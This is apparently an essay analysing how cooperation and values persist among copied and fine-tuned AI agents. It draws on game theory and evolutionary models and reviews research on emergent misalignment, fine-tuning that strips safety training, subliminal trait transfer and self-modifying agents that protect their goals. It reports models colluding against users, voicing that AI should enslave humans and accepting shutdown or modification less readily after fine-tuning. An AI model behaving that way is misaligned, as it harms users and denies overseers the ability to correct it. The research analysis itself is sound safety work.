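In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way for software to cooperate even in a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each player submits a program, which can read the other player's code before acting. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player can do better by replacing only its own.

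A very simple program can sustain cooperation. It compares its partner's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it earn b − c each. If one of them submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched earns at most 0, so neither has a reason to switch.

But the first edit ends this cooperation, even if it only renames a variable. A program that cooperates only with exact copies would not cooperate even with Hintze's harmless mutant, which has a garbled comment. Suppose that harmless edits occur in 1% of copies and that two agents are each 50 generations from a common ancestor. The probability that all 100 copies were exact, so that the agents' code still matches, is 37%.

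Programs could compare only the code that decides whether to cooperate, since a shorter text is likely to have fewer edits. A language model has no separate part that makes this decision, because its behaviour depends on its weights as a whole and its instructions.

A program can also look for a mathematical proof that its partner will cooperate with it, and cooperate if it finds one. Barasz and colleagues described programs of this kind in 2014. Two such programs cooperate when they meet, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate. If S were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate itself, making S true. The system can verify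 this reasoning, so it can prove S, and both programs cooperate.

The two programs can cooperate even if they are written quite differently, as long as each can prove what the other will do. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) notes that researchers have achieved this only for agents written in a special logical language, and considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent.

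In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a different approach, in which a program cooperates straight away with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its partner playing against it and copies what the partner does. If the partner follows the same rule, the simulated partner may run a simulation too, and so on until one of the simulated programs cooperates straight away. Every program further up the chain then copies that choice, so the two always cooperate.

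The c/b condition applies here as well. The program returns a partner's extra cooperation with probability 1 − ε, so the partner gains by cooperating if 1 − ε is greater than c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, this holds for any ε below two thirds. With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors but needs longer chains of nested simulations, averaging 19 at ε = 0.05. Harmless edits make no difference because the program checks only what its partner does. But it must be able to run the partner's complete code, and the partner must not be able to detect the simulation and behave differently in it. A partner built on a language model would therefore have to hand over its weights and instructions.

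**Similarity.** Oesterheld and colleagues proposed a third method in 2023 that needs much less information. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) describes it as giving each program a single number that measures how much it differs from its partner. A program can cooperate whenever the difference is small. If one side changed its program to defect more, the difference would grow and the partner would defect too. If the number measures behaviour, harmless edits hardly affect it. The method depends on a measure that both sides can trust, which the 2023 work assumed was available.

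Reading code has been difficult in practice. Glass describes an open tournament in 2013 in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models make this more practical because they can read a program, or a plain description of a strategy, and judge how it will behave.

### Tests with language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. After the researchers removed the comments and replaced every name in the code with a random string, the model was still right 84% of the time. A program that looks for an exact match would have failed to recognise any of the rewritten strategies.

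How accurate such judgements need to be depends on how common cooperators are. Suppose b = 3 and c = 1, and that discriminating agents help whoever they judge to be another discriminator. If their judgements are equally reliable for discriminators and defectors, they earn more than defectors once they exceed the following share of the population:

| Correct judgements | Share needed |
|---|---|
| 60% or fewer | Impossible |
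| 70% | 38% |
| 84% | 12% |
| 95% | 3% |
| 100% | Any |

So 84% accuracy would be enough for an established cooperative population, but not for a few cooperators among many defectors. Newer models probably read code better than o4-mini, but the test included no strategies written to deceive a reader, which a defector would have reason to write.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs for repeated games, after seeing their opponent's code from the previous round of programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where that helped. They then put the average payoffs into the replicator equation, without mutation. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of non-deceptive agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. In a more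 complex game about collecting coins on a grid, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over from every starting mix. Access to code therefore did not guarantee cooperation. The programs also made less use of the opponent's code after the first round of programs, as agents came to rely on the history of play.

Glass tested strategies written in plain English. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum equally or takes all of it. A language model reads both players' strategies and determines which choice the dictator's strategy implies. Wording affects the model's result much less than it would affect an exact-match program's, but the model sometimes misreads a strategy. In this game, a player gains about five times as much from being shared with as it loses by sharing, so a strategy loses far more when it is misread as selfish than when it wrongly shares.

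In Glass's tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared only with strategies that would share with it, and a strategy that always took came last. The second-placed strategy refused to share with anyone who subsidised defectors, and it shared with only two of the other eight. Another strategy treated each partner as that partner would treat an unconditional cooperator. It and the second-placed strategy took from each other, although both shared with the winner. Forks of an AI model could become divided in a similar way if they developed different ideas of whom to punish, even if none of them became selfish. The ranking is weak evidence because it depends on Glass's choice of strategies.

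Kundu and colleagues told nine language models that a partner's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, then had them play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine always defected when told the similarity was 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%.

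Many of the models used reasoning that implies the c/b condition. If a partner will make the same choice with probability p and otherwise defect, cooperating earns pb − c more than defecting, so it is the better choice when p exceeds c/b. In this game b = 2 and c = 1, so the break-even point is 50%, somewhat below the similarity at which most models switched to cooperating. When the researchers raised the benefit, three of the five models they retested already cooperated almost always at similarities of 10% to 30%.

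This reasoning is controversial because an agent's choice is evidence of what a similar partner will do but doesn't cause the partner's choice. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker and defected even at 100% similarity. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. These percentages are rough because each setting had only ten samples.

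Most models responded in nearly the same way whether the similarity score supposedly reflected moral judgements, personality tests or expert knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 even cooperated on the basis of similarity in random coin tosses and die rolls. When the models rated each other after reading each other's answers and reasoning, they gave high scores even on a difficult knowledge test where their answers often differed. These ratings led to more cooperation than a plain count of matching answers did, but the increase came from generous scoring rather than better recognition.

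Measuring similarity by how often two agents give the same answers has a serious weakness when agents have been modified. A fork changed only to exploit its partners would still answer almost every other question as the original does. Its similarity score would be close to 100%, so the original would cooperate with it. A useful score would have to measure behaviour in the kind of interaction at stake.

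Certainty would require an exact copy. Kundu and colleagues point out that two agents with the same weights are exact copies only if they also share the same numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Two customers who run the same model with different instructions therefore don't have exact copies. Kundu and colleagues also warn that similar agents may collude against their users, in which case better recognition would make the problem worse.

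### Keeping copies together

Cooperators do not need to recognise one another if they mostly meet close relatives. Blokhuis, Nghe and colleagues (2019), in *Transient Compartmentalization dynamics in the presence of mutations and noise*, model a mixture of ribozymes, which are RNA molecules that do useful work, and parasites, which do none. Small random samples of the mixture go into separate compartments, such as droplets, and multiply there. Copying errors turn some ribozymes into parasites. Selection then favours the compartments with the most ribozymes, and the contents of the surviving compartments mix before the cycle starts again.

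If most compartments start with a single molecule, a ribozyme shares its compartment only with its own descendants. Suppose that parasites and ribozymes copy equally fast and that a fraction μ of ribozyme copies are faulty. After g doublings, ribozymes make up about e^(−0.69μg) of a compartment that started with one. If such a compartment is s times as likely to survive selection as one with only parasites, ribozymes persist as long as

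μ < ln s / (0.69g).

With s = 10 and ten doublings, the ribozymes can survive even if 33% of copies are faulty. With 20 doublings, the limit is 17%. Mixing and selecting more often therefore protects them, because parasites have less time to build up inside a compartment. In a single well-mixed pool, ribozymes without a speed advantage could not survive any steady one-way loss.

The model follows an experiment with droplets in which parasites copied 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as the ribozyme. The ribozyme disappeared fastest without droplets, more slowly with droplets alone, and most slowly when the experimenters also selected among droplets. Selection is essential to the benefit. In a version of the model where ribozymes copy faster than parasites and there is no selection among compartments, small compartments harm the ribozymes by stopping them from competing directly with parasites.

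Living cells can also form groups by staying together after they divide. *Games of multicellularity* (Kaveh, Veller and Nowak, 2016) models groups that grow this way to a maximum size and then release single cells, which start new groups. Cells play the donation game only within their group, and each daughter cell switches between cooperation and defection with probability u.

In groups of two, a cell's partner is its parent or its daughter. When the two types are equally common, a cooperator has a cooperating partner with probability 1 − u, and a defector has one with probability u. Cooperators therefore receive help more often by 1 − 2u, and they do better than defectors if this difference exceeds c/b, or

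u < ½(1 − c/b).

For b/c = 5, the limit is 40%. It falls in larger groups, because more divisions separate the members from one another:

| Maximum group size | Highest rate at which cooperators are the majority |
|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0% |
| 3 | 37.3% |
| 5 | 33.5% |
| 10 | 28.1% |
| 20 | 23.1% |

For groups of three or more, these figures assume weak selection. They are far above the 4% at which one-way changes destroyed tit-for-tat in the ten-round game. This is partly because changes here go both ways, and partly because every new group starts from a single cell, which separates the descendants of cooperators from those of defectors however mixed the old groups had become.

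An AI developer could use the same method by copying a new team from one stored model for each job and keeping the models whose teams did best. The agents would not need to recognise one another, and changes made during one job would not carry over to the next unless the developer kept them. But selection among teams preserves only what the developer measures. If teams whose reviewers approve each other's faulty code finish more jobs, a developer who counts finished jobs will rate those teams best.

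## What changes when an AI model is copied or fine-tuned

Copying an AI model introduces almost no errors. Nearly all heritable change comes from what people do to a copy afterwards, whereas viruses mutate mostly while their genomes are being copied.

### Copying without errors

A model with 8 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. Suppose a computer gets one bit in 100 trillion wrong when it copies a file. By Eigen's formula for intact copies, about 0.13% of copies would contain an error. If each copy served as the original for the next, errors would accumulate, and the thousandth copy would have a 72% chance of containing at least one.

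Checksums keep copying errors from accumulating. The computer calculates a checksum for the new copy, compares it with the original's, and makes another copy if the two differ. A damaged file has only about a one in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching a 256-bit checksum by accident. In evolutionary terms, this makes every copying error lethal, and Eigen's model has no error threshold when all mutants die.

Files can also decay in storage. A simple protection is to keep three copies and, at each check, reset every bit to the value found in at least two of them. If a bit goes wrong with probability p between checks, this fails only when at least two copies have the same bit wrong, which has a probability of about 3p². If p is one in 100 trillion and checks are daily, the chance that an 8-billion-weight model changes at all in a million years is about one in 70 million.

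### The lock-in argument

*AGI and lock in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues from this kind of reliability that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in every area, would make it feasible to preserve detailed values perfectly. Institutions run by such AI could then pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a digital system can store complex values. Later readers have to interpret a written constitution, but they could restart a stored AI in its original state and ask it what it wants. Error correction keeps the stored version exact, and copies in many places protect it against the loss of any one site. They conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt an institution built on such a system.

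Suppose an archive keeps copies at ten sites, each with a 1% chance of destruction per year, and the survivors replace any that are lost. If the losses are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in 100 billion billion. But if there is also a one in 10,000 chance each year of an event that destroys all ten together, the archive lasts about 10,000 years on average, however good its error correction. The institution that keeps the archive must also be powerful enough to defend itself and must continue to run the stored version.

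The argument therefore describes what a determined institution could do, not what happens in a market. An exact copy in an archive leaves no descendants unless somebody runs it, and customers may prefer a modified version.

A developer who makes a million verified copies of a model a day gets a million identical files, so fast copying alone doesn't introduce copying errors like those in biology.

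### Identical weights, different behaviour

An agent's behaviour depends on its system prompt (its standing instructions), any memory of earlier tasks and the rest of the context, which is the text the model is currently processing, as well as on its weights. Most agents also choose their words partly at random. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites tests in which testers repeated a question to the same version of an OpenAI model. GPT-3.5 gave conflicting answers 2.8% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 7.0% of the time.

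A small difference in the system prompt can change a model's behaviour far more than chance does. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in a way that gave it a preference for wolves. The system prompt used during fine-tuning called the model ChatGPT. When they tested the model with the same prompt, 98% of its answers about its favourite animal mentioned wolves, compared with 1% when the prompt called it Qwen.

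Kaplan found a similar split in a more serious trait. He fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason step by step before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model answered test questions about its values much like a model trained only on correct advice, even when 75% of the advice was harmful, and differed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless text also hid some of the change, so the model reconsidering its first answer can't fully explain the effect. A fork can therefore inherit a change that goes unnoticed until a customer turns off reasoning to save money.

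Differences in instructions and memory count as mutations only if people copy them along with the model. A customer who clones an agent with its instructions and accumulated notes passes both on to the clone. If every job starts from the stored model with an empty memory, whatever the agent picked up in its last job is lost.

Models with the same name may also have different weights, because a provider can point the name at an updated version. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 under one such name twice, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test. An agent that recognised its copies by name could have mistaken the later model for the earlier one.

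### Family trees of models

People make forks, or modified copies, of a model by fine-tuning it, merging it with another, compressing it, or giving it new standing instructions. Many forks end up on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models there and reconstructed family trees from the forks' listed parent models.

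Model family trees are very uneven. IBM's Granite 3.1 and its descendants form a family of 147 models over five generations. Five of the original model's 18 children were fine-tuned, and the rest were compressed. Only two, both fine-tuned, had children of their own. Many families consist mainly of one popular model and its direct offspring, but some lineages on the site are nearly 40 generations deep, long enough for small losses to add up.

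Laufer and colleagues measured inheritance using metadata, such as a model's licence, languages and task. The licence differed between parent and child in 15% of about 320,000 pairs, and the task in 23%. If 15% of licences changed in every generation and none changed back, 44% of models would still have the original licence after five generations.

The changes also have a strong direction. Laufer and colleagues ordered the 20 most common licences so that 84% of licence changes followed the order. Choosing the best-fitting order exaggerates the bias a little, but if the changes went in random directions, only about half would follow it. For tasks, 95% of changes followed a single order.

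Forks' licences tended to drop restrictions on use, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Forks also listed fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their documentation was about half as long as the parent's. How quickly licences change is weak evidence of how easily training alters behaviour, because anyone can replace a licence by editing a line of text. A licence does resemble a value in one respect, since the original developer may require every descendant to carry it.

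Siblings, meaning forks of the same parent, were more alike than parent and child. This is a surprisingly demanding result. Suppose a trait changes with probability μ, always to the same new value. Parent and child then agree with probability 1 − μ, while two siblings agree with probability

(1 − μ)² + μ².

Siblings agree with each other more often than with their parent only if μ, the chance that a trait changes between parent and child, is greater than one half. If a trait can change to several different values, μ must be higher still. So for at least some of the metadata, most children must have changed in the same way. At their average rates, licences and tasks change too rarely to explain this. Part of the explanation may be that Hugging Face labels a fine-tuned model with its parent's name, so siblings share a label that their parent lacks.

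There is some evidence that models in the same family also behave alike. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audited 21 open models and found that their tendency to refuse or comply with requests was stable within model families, across generations and sizes. This may be because developers repeat their safety training for each new release. Customers who fine-tune a model have less reason to repeat that training.

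Some people modify a model specifically to remove one of its values. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) found about 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small open models. The sample it selected for study included coding models, safety filters, and models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests.

### What harmless fine-tuning does

Most customers fine-tune a model to make it better at a job. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also affects safety. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on widely used datasets of ordinary questions and answers, then gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

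| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

All five changes made the models less safe, although no one intended this. Requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among those where safety declined most. Deliberately fine-tuning on harmful examples had a much larger effect, with 100 examples raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%.

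Those models are now obsolete, but researchers have found the same effect in many later ones. *SafeTune* (2026) lists replications across families of open models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on only 100 harmless examples. The models complied with more than 52% of harmful requests, even when the researchers chose the examples whose training updates conflicted least with safety training.

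*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning weakens safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of a response, or only a small share of the weights, so that later training easily overwrites it. Models may also be "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training. If that is right, fine-tuning is inherently biased towards undoing safety training, and the values a developer adds at the end of training will be among the first that forks lose.

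Fine-tuning also has random effects. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models fine-tuned in nearly the same way and found that randomness in training alone made them differ in harmfulness. A typical fine-tune thus shifts a model's behavior in one direction, with some random variation.

A fork that loses its safety training can still compete with the original under evolutionary selection if it remains useful. Qi and colleagues found that their fine-tuned models were still good at ordinary tasks, and that some models trained to comply with harmful requests did slightly better on a few of them.

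A low harmfulness rate may mean that a fork has kept its values or that it has lost some of its abilities. Qi and colleagues found that longer training did not always raise the harmfulness rate further, probably because the overtrained models had become worse at answering harmful requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares the harmfulness of responses with their coherence, because fine-tuning can damage both safety and coherence.

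### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can also change unrelated behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to give malicious advice and assert that AI should enslave humans.

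The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models showed almost no effect. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become misaligned. Neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user in each example had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the intention the training examples imply, which means that one sentence in each request can determine whether a fork keeps its values.

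Other researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and examples of cheating on tasks. Its size varies widely. Betley and colleagues cite a misalignment rate of up to 40% after training on harmful advice. Kaplan cites a study by Dickson in which nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.68% of the time, up from 0.07%. The rate doubled when Dickson asked for answers in a structured data format. Betley and colleagues also found more misalignment when the test questions resembled the training examples, so a rate measured with one set of questions may not hold for another.

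The leading explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour depend on the same internal features of a model, so training that strengthens one of these features for one task strengthens it everywhere. Betley and colleagues describe work that identified a "toxic persona" feature, which became active on unrelated questions after training on insecure code. Other researchers reduced misalignment by suppressing similar features.

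However, fine-tuning that changes one behaviour does not change all the others equally. The insecure-code models still mostly refused explicitly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so, but did not become broadly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could use a model's internal activity before fine-tuning to predict how aligned its answers to different questions would be afterwards. This suggests that the base model partly determines which values change together. Forks of the same base may therefore share weak points, even if different customers make them for different purposes.

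An average score can hide such changes. In Kaplan's preliminary test of seven aspects of alignment, the models' overall score did not change after harmful fine-tuning, but there were clear shifts in whether they declined resources they did not need and whether they accepted being stopped or modified. He then wrote new questions for both aspects, and the models again became more self-interested. They also complied with harmful requests more often. Fine-tuning on correct advice caused a much smaller shift.

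Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on a fairly small number of harmless examples, even from another field, notably reduced emergent misalignment. In the same work, misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the training examples were insecure code. This apparent threshold in the model's answers does not necessarily mean there is one in its weights, since Kaplan's model showed a threshold only with its reasoning switched on.

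### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often train one model on text that another has written. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, July 2025) reported that this can pass on traits even when the text is unrelated to them. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), a fuller account, describes a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt telling it to love owls. The teacher wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except digits, spaces and basic punctuation, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the results. The student named owls as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

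Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data. The student gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of aligned teachers. In a more realistic test, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on school mathematics problems. The researchers kept only correct solutions that another model had not flagged as misaligned, yet about 8% of the student's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned.

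Traits passed between copies of the same base model, but not reliably between different ones. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly started from the same weights. This suggests that the numbers contained no hidden reference to owls, since other models should have picked that up too. GPT-4.1 nano's preferences also did not change when it had the numbers in its context but was not trained on them.

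Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem that explains why the shared starting point matters. When the student learns by reducing a squared error, the argument is short. Let the teacher and student start with the same weights, and let the teacher's training move its weights by a small step d. On the student's training data, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the weights. To imitate the teacher, the student takes a small step in the direction JᵀJd. The overlap between the two steps is proportional to

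d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²,

which cannot be negative. Whatever the data are about, the student moves in the teacher's direction, except in the rare case where the overlap is exactly zero. If the two models start from different weights, they have different matrices and the guarantee disappears.

The theorem gives only the direction of a single small step, so it doesn't predict how large the effect will be after long training. Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile in practice. In the open models they studied, traits passed on only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. The size of the add-on, called its rank, had to be neither too small nor too large. In one series of tests, the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers at rank 32 but only 10% at rank 512, close to the 9% of an untrained model. The effect vanished when all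 the weights were free to change. It also weakened or disappeared if the system prompt changed after training, as in the wolf example, and it never appeared in Llama 3.1.

OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether their explanation covers the GPT results, which were stronger and more consistent. The effect occurs in some settings, but there is little reason to think most traits pass on this way whenever one model trains on another's text.

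When a fork picks up traits from a related model whose text it trains on, a family tree no longer captures all inheritance. Bacteria similarly pick up genes from neighbours that are not their parents. This could create a feedback loop. If misaligned forks became more common, they would write more of the text that developers use for training, which would raise the rate at which related models become misaligned. The mutation rate would then depend on the share of misaligned forks in the population, whereas the models of cooperation in earlier sections mostly keep it fixed.

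### Why there is no single mutation rate

A figure such as 15% or 16% from these studies can't be used directly as μ in the equations, because it depends first on what counts as a change. Full fine-tuning alters nearly every weight, so if a change in weights counts, every fine-tuned copy is a mutant. The share is 15% if only a change of licence counts, and 23% if only a change of task does.

Behaviour raises a different problem. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama-2's harmfulness rate on the Alpaca data rose to 16%. That is the share of requests to which one fork gave a very harmful response. The mutation rate is the share of forks that change. These could be related in very different ways:

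| | Every fork is slightly harmful | A few forks are very harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Forks that give harmful responses | 100% | 16% |
| Harmful responses from each of those forks | 16% | 100% |
| Average harmfulness | 16% | 16% |
| After discarding the worst fifth of forks | 16% | 0% |

The two populations have the same transmission loss in the Price equation. But selection works only on differences between forks, so a developer could repair the second population by testing forks and discarding the bad ones, but not the first. Deliberate removal of refusals is closer to the second case. Fine-tuning on harmless data seems closer to the first, because harm increased in all five of Qi and colleagues' comparisons.

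Eigen's formula also assumes that each site changes independently, and emergent misalignment breaks that assumption. Suppose an agent has ten values, each with a 2% chance of being lost when the agent is forked. If the losses are independent, 82% of forks keep all ten values and almost none lose them all. If the values are always lost together, 98% of forks keep all ten and 2% keep none.

If only fully intact forks count as the favoured type, the condition αQ > 1 requires an advantage of about 22% when losses are independent but only 2% when they are linked. Linked losses therefore make it easier for the complete set of values to persist. They also make a change easier to detect, because a test of any one value reveals the loss of the others. However, the forks that do change keep none of the values that could have limited the damage. Real models lie between these extremes, and Kaplan's results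 suggest that testing one value, or an average of many, can miss a change in another. *SafeTune* likewise warns against relying on a single safety benchmark.

Separate forks can also change in similar ways, as is likely when thousands of customers fine-tune the same base model on the same popular dataset. A million such forks provide much less variety for selection than a million organisms with independent mutations.

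The studies show the direction of change more clearly than its rate. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to weaken refusals, and licences tend to lose restrictions. Changes in the opposite direction are possible, as the experiments with harmless examples show, but researchers have measured them much less often. This gap is serious because a small flow back from defection was enough to restore cooperation in the tit-for-tat model. Refusal rates are also weak evidence about cooperation between agents.

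The replicator-mutator equation can represent much of this complexity, because its probabilities qⱼᵢ can differ between pairs of types rather than all depending on a single μ. To estimate these probabilities for AI agents, researchers would have to randomly sample the forks that people use, weight each by how much it runs, and compare its behaviour with its parent's. The experiments described here used forks that the researchers had made or picked themselves, and the Hugging Face study covered a huge population but examined only its metadata.

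## Agents that design or train their own successors

People chose the training data for the forks described so far. An agent that modifies itself or designs its successor makes that choice itself, and if it has goals, it may avoid changes that threaten them. But it can also misjudge the effects of its changes, or train on its own output without anyone checking what it loses.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

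In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improvement will lead almost all advanced AI systems to protect their goals from modification. He assumes that the agent has a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent wants them. The agent uses its current utility function to score the futures that possible successors would bring about. A successor with different goals will usually do less to achieve the current ones, so it gets a lower score.

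In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books. The changed agent would work against its old goal for as long as it ran. An agent that can foresee this has a strong reason to examine each change carefully before making it.

This reasoning favours keeping the same goals only if other things are equal. Suppose each available upgrade doubles an agent's abilities but diverts 10% of its effort to some new goal. Judged by the agent's current goals, the upgraded version is worth 1.8 times as much as the existing one, so the agent accepts. Its successor faces the same choice and accepts too. After seven upgrades, only 48% of the effort goes to the original goal, although every agent in the lineage made the best choice by its own goals.

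Omohundro himself describes three exceptions, in which an agent has a reason to change its values. Two are obscure: an agent whose utility function refers to its own stored utility function, and an agent so short of storage that it deletes parts it does not expect to use. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflicts. An agent may gain by giving itself a desire to retaliate even when doing so harms it, and then showing its opponent the change to make the threat credible. A defector whose partners can read its code could similarly gain by turning itself into a conditional cooperator.

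An agent might also copy itself as protection against damage. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that the agent would spread its copies over many places but still usually try to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of its copies' commitment. A checksum could show whether a copy is exact now, but not how the copy will later modify itself.

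Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned one. In one example, Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue, but she will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a button. She paints on the first day without pressing it, and does no painting on the second, when she no longer has the goal.

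In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a critic argues that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up a necessary means to it. Another participant says that an agent that scores every future moment by its present goals will protect those goals, while an agent that scores each future moment by whatever goals it will have then would want to give itself very easy goals at once. A defender of the paper accepts that AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

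The critic is right about the first kind of agent, the kind Omohundro has in mind. But whether an AI agent is of that kind depends on how people built and trained it. Language models also have no separate utility function to copy into a successor, so even a model that tried to pass on its goals might lack a method for doing so.

### Small errors in optimising

In 2016, Everitt and colleagues proved that being able to modify itself does not harm a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of its changes and judges them by its current goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that this is no longer true if the agent makes even slightly suboptimal choices.

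In the model, the agent takes an action at each step and also chooses its policy for the next step. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 per step and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so its expected total discounted reward from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ). The agent is a good but imperfect optimiser whose initial plan falls short of the best possible plan by at most ε.

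Suppose the agent's self-modifications lead to a policy at step t that loses an amount δ of future value, measured from step t. Seen from the start, this loss is worth only γ^(t−1) δ. The starting plan can fall short by no more than ε, so γ^(t−1) δ ≤ ε. The loss at step t can therefore be as large as

δ = ε / γ^(t−1),

until it reaches the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the agent can achieve at most 100. If ε is 0.01, its starting plan is within a hundredth of a percent of that maximum. But the possible loss grows tenfold about every 229 steps, and after 917 steps the agent may have lost everything. With γ = 0.9 and an equally small relative error, that can happen after only 88 steps, because an agent that discounts the future more heavily cares less today about a bad successor in the distant future.

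Tětek and colleagues consider a perfect optimiser whose utility function differs from the correct one by up to ε at each step, and find that it can lose at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, that is 2 out of 100, however many times the agent modifies itself. The same holds for agents with mistaken beliefs about the world. Such agents have no reason to change themselves in ways they judge to be worse, so they also would not correct a mistake in their goals.

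These are worst cases, since Tětek and colleagues show that some agents come close to the limit for imperfect optimisers, but not that typical agents do. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They do show that an agent can want to keep its goals, choose almost perfectly at the start, and still end up with a successor that is useless for those goals.

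### How far AI designs its successors now

Harris wrote in April 2026 that AI systems already play a substantial role in designing the next generation. Published research systems automate several parts of this work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) groups these systems by whether the agent changes its model's weights, its memory, its tools, or its workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers).

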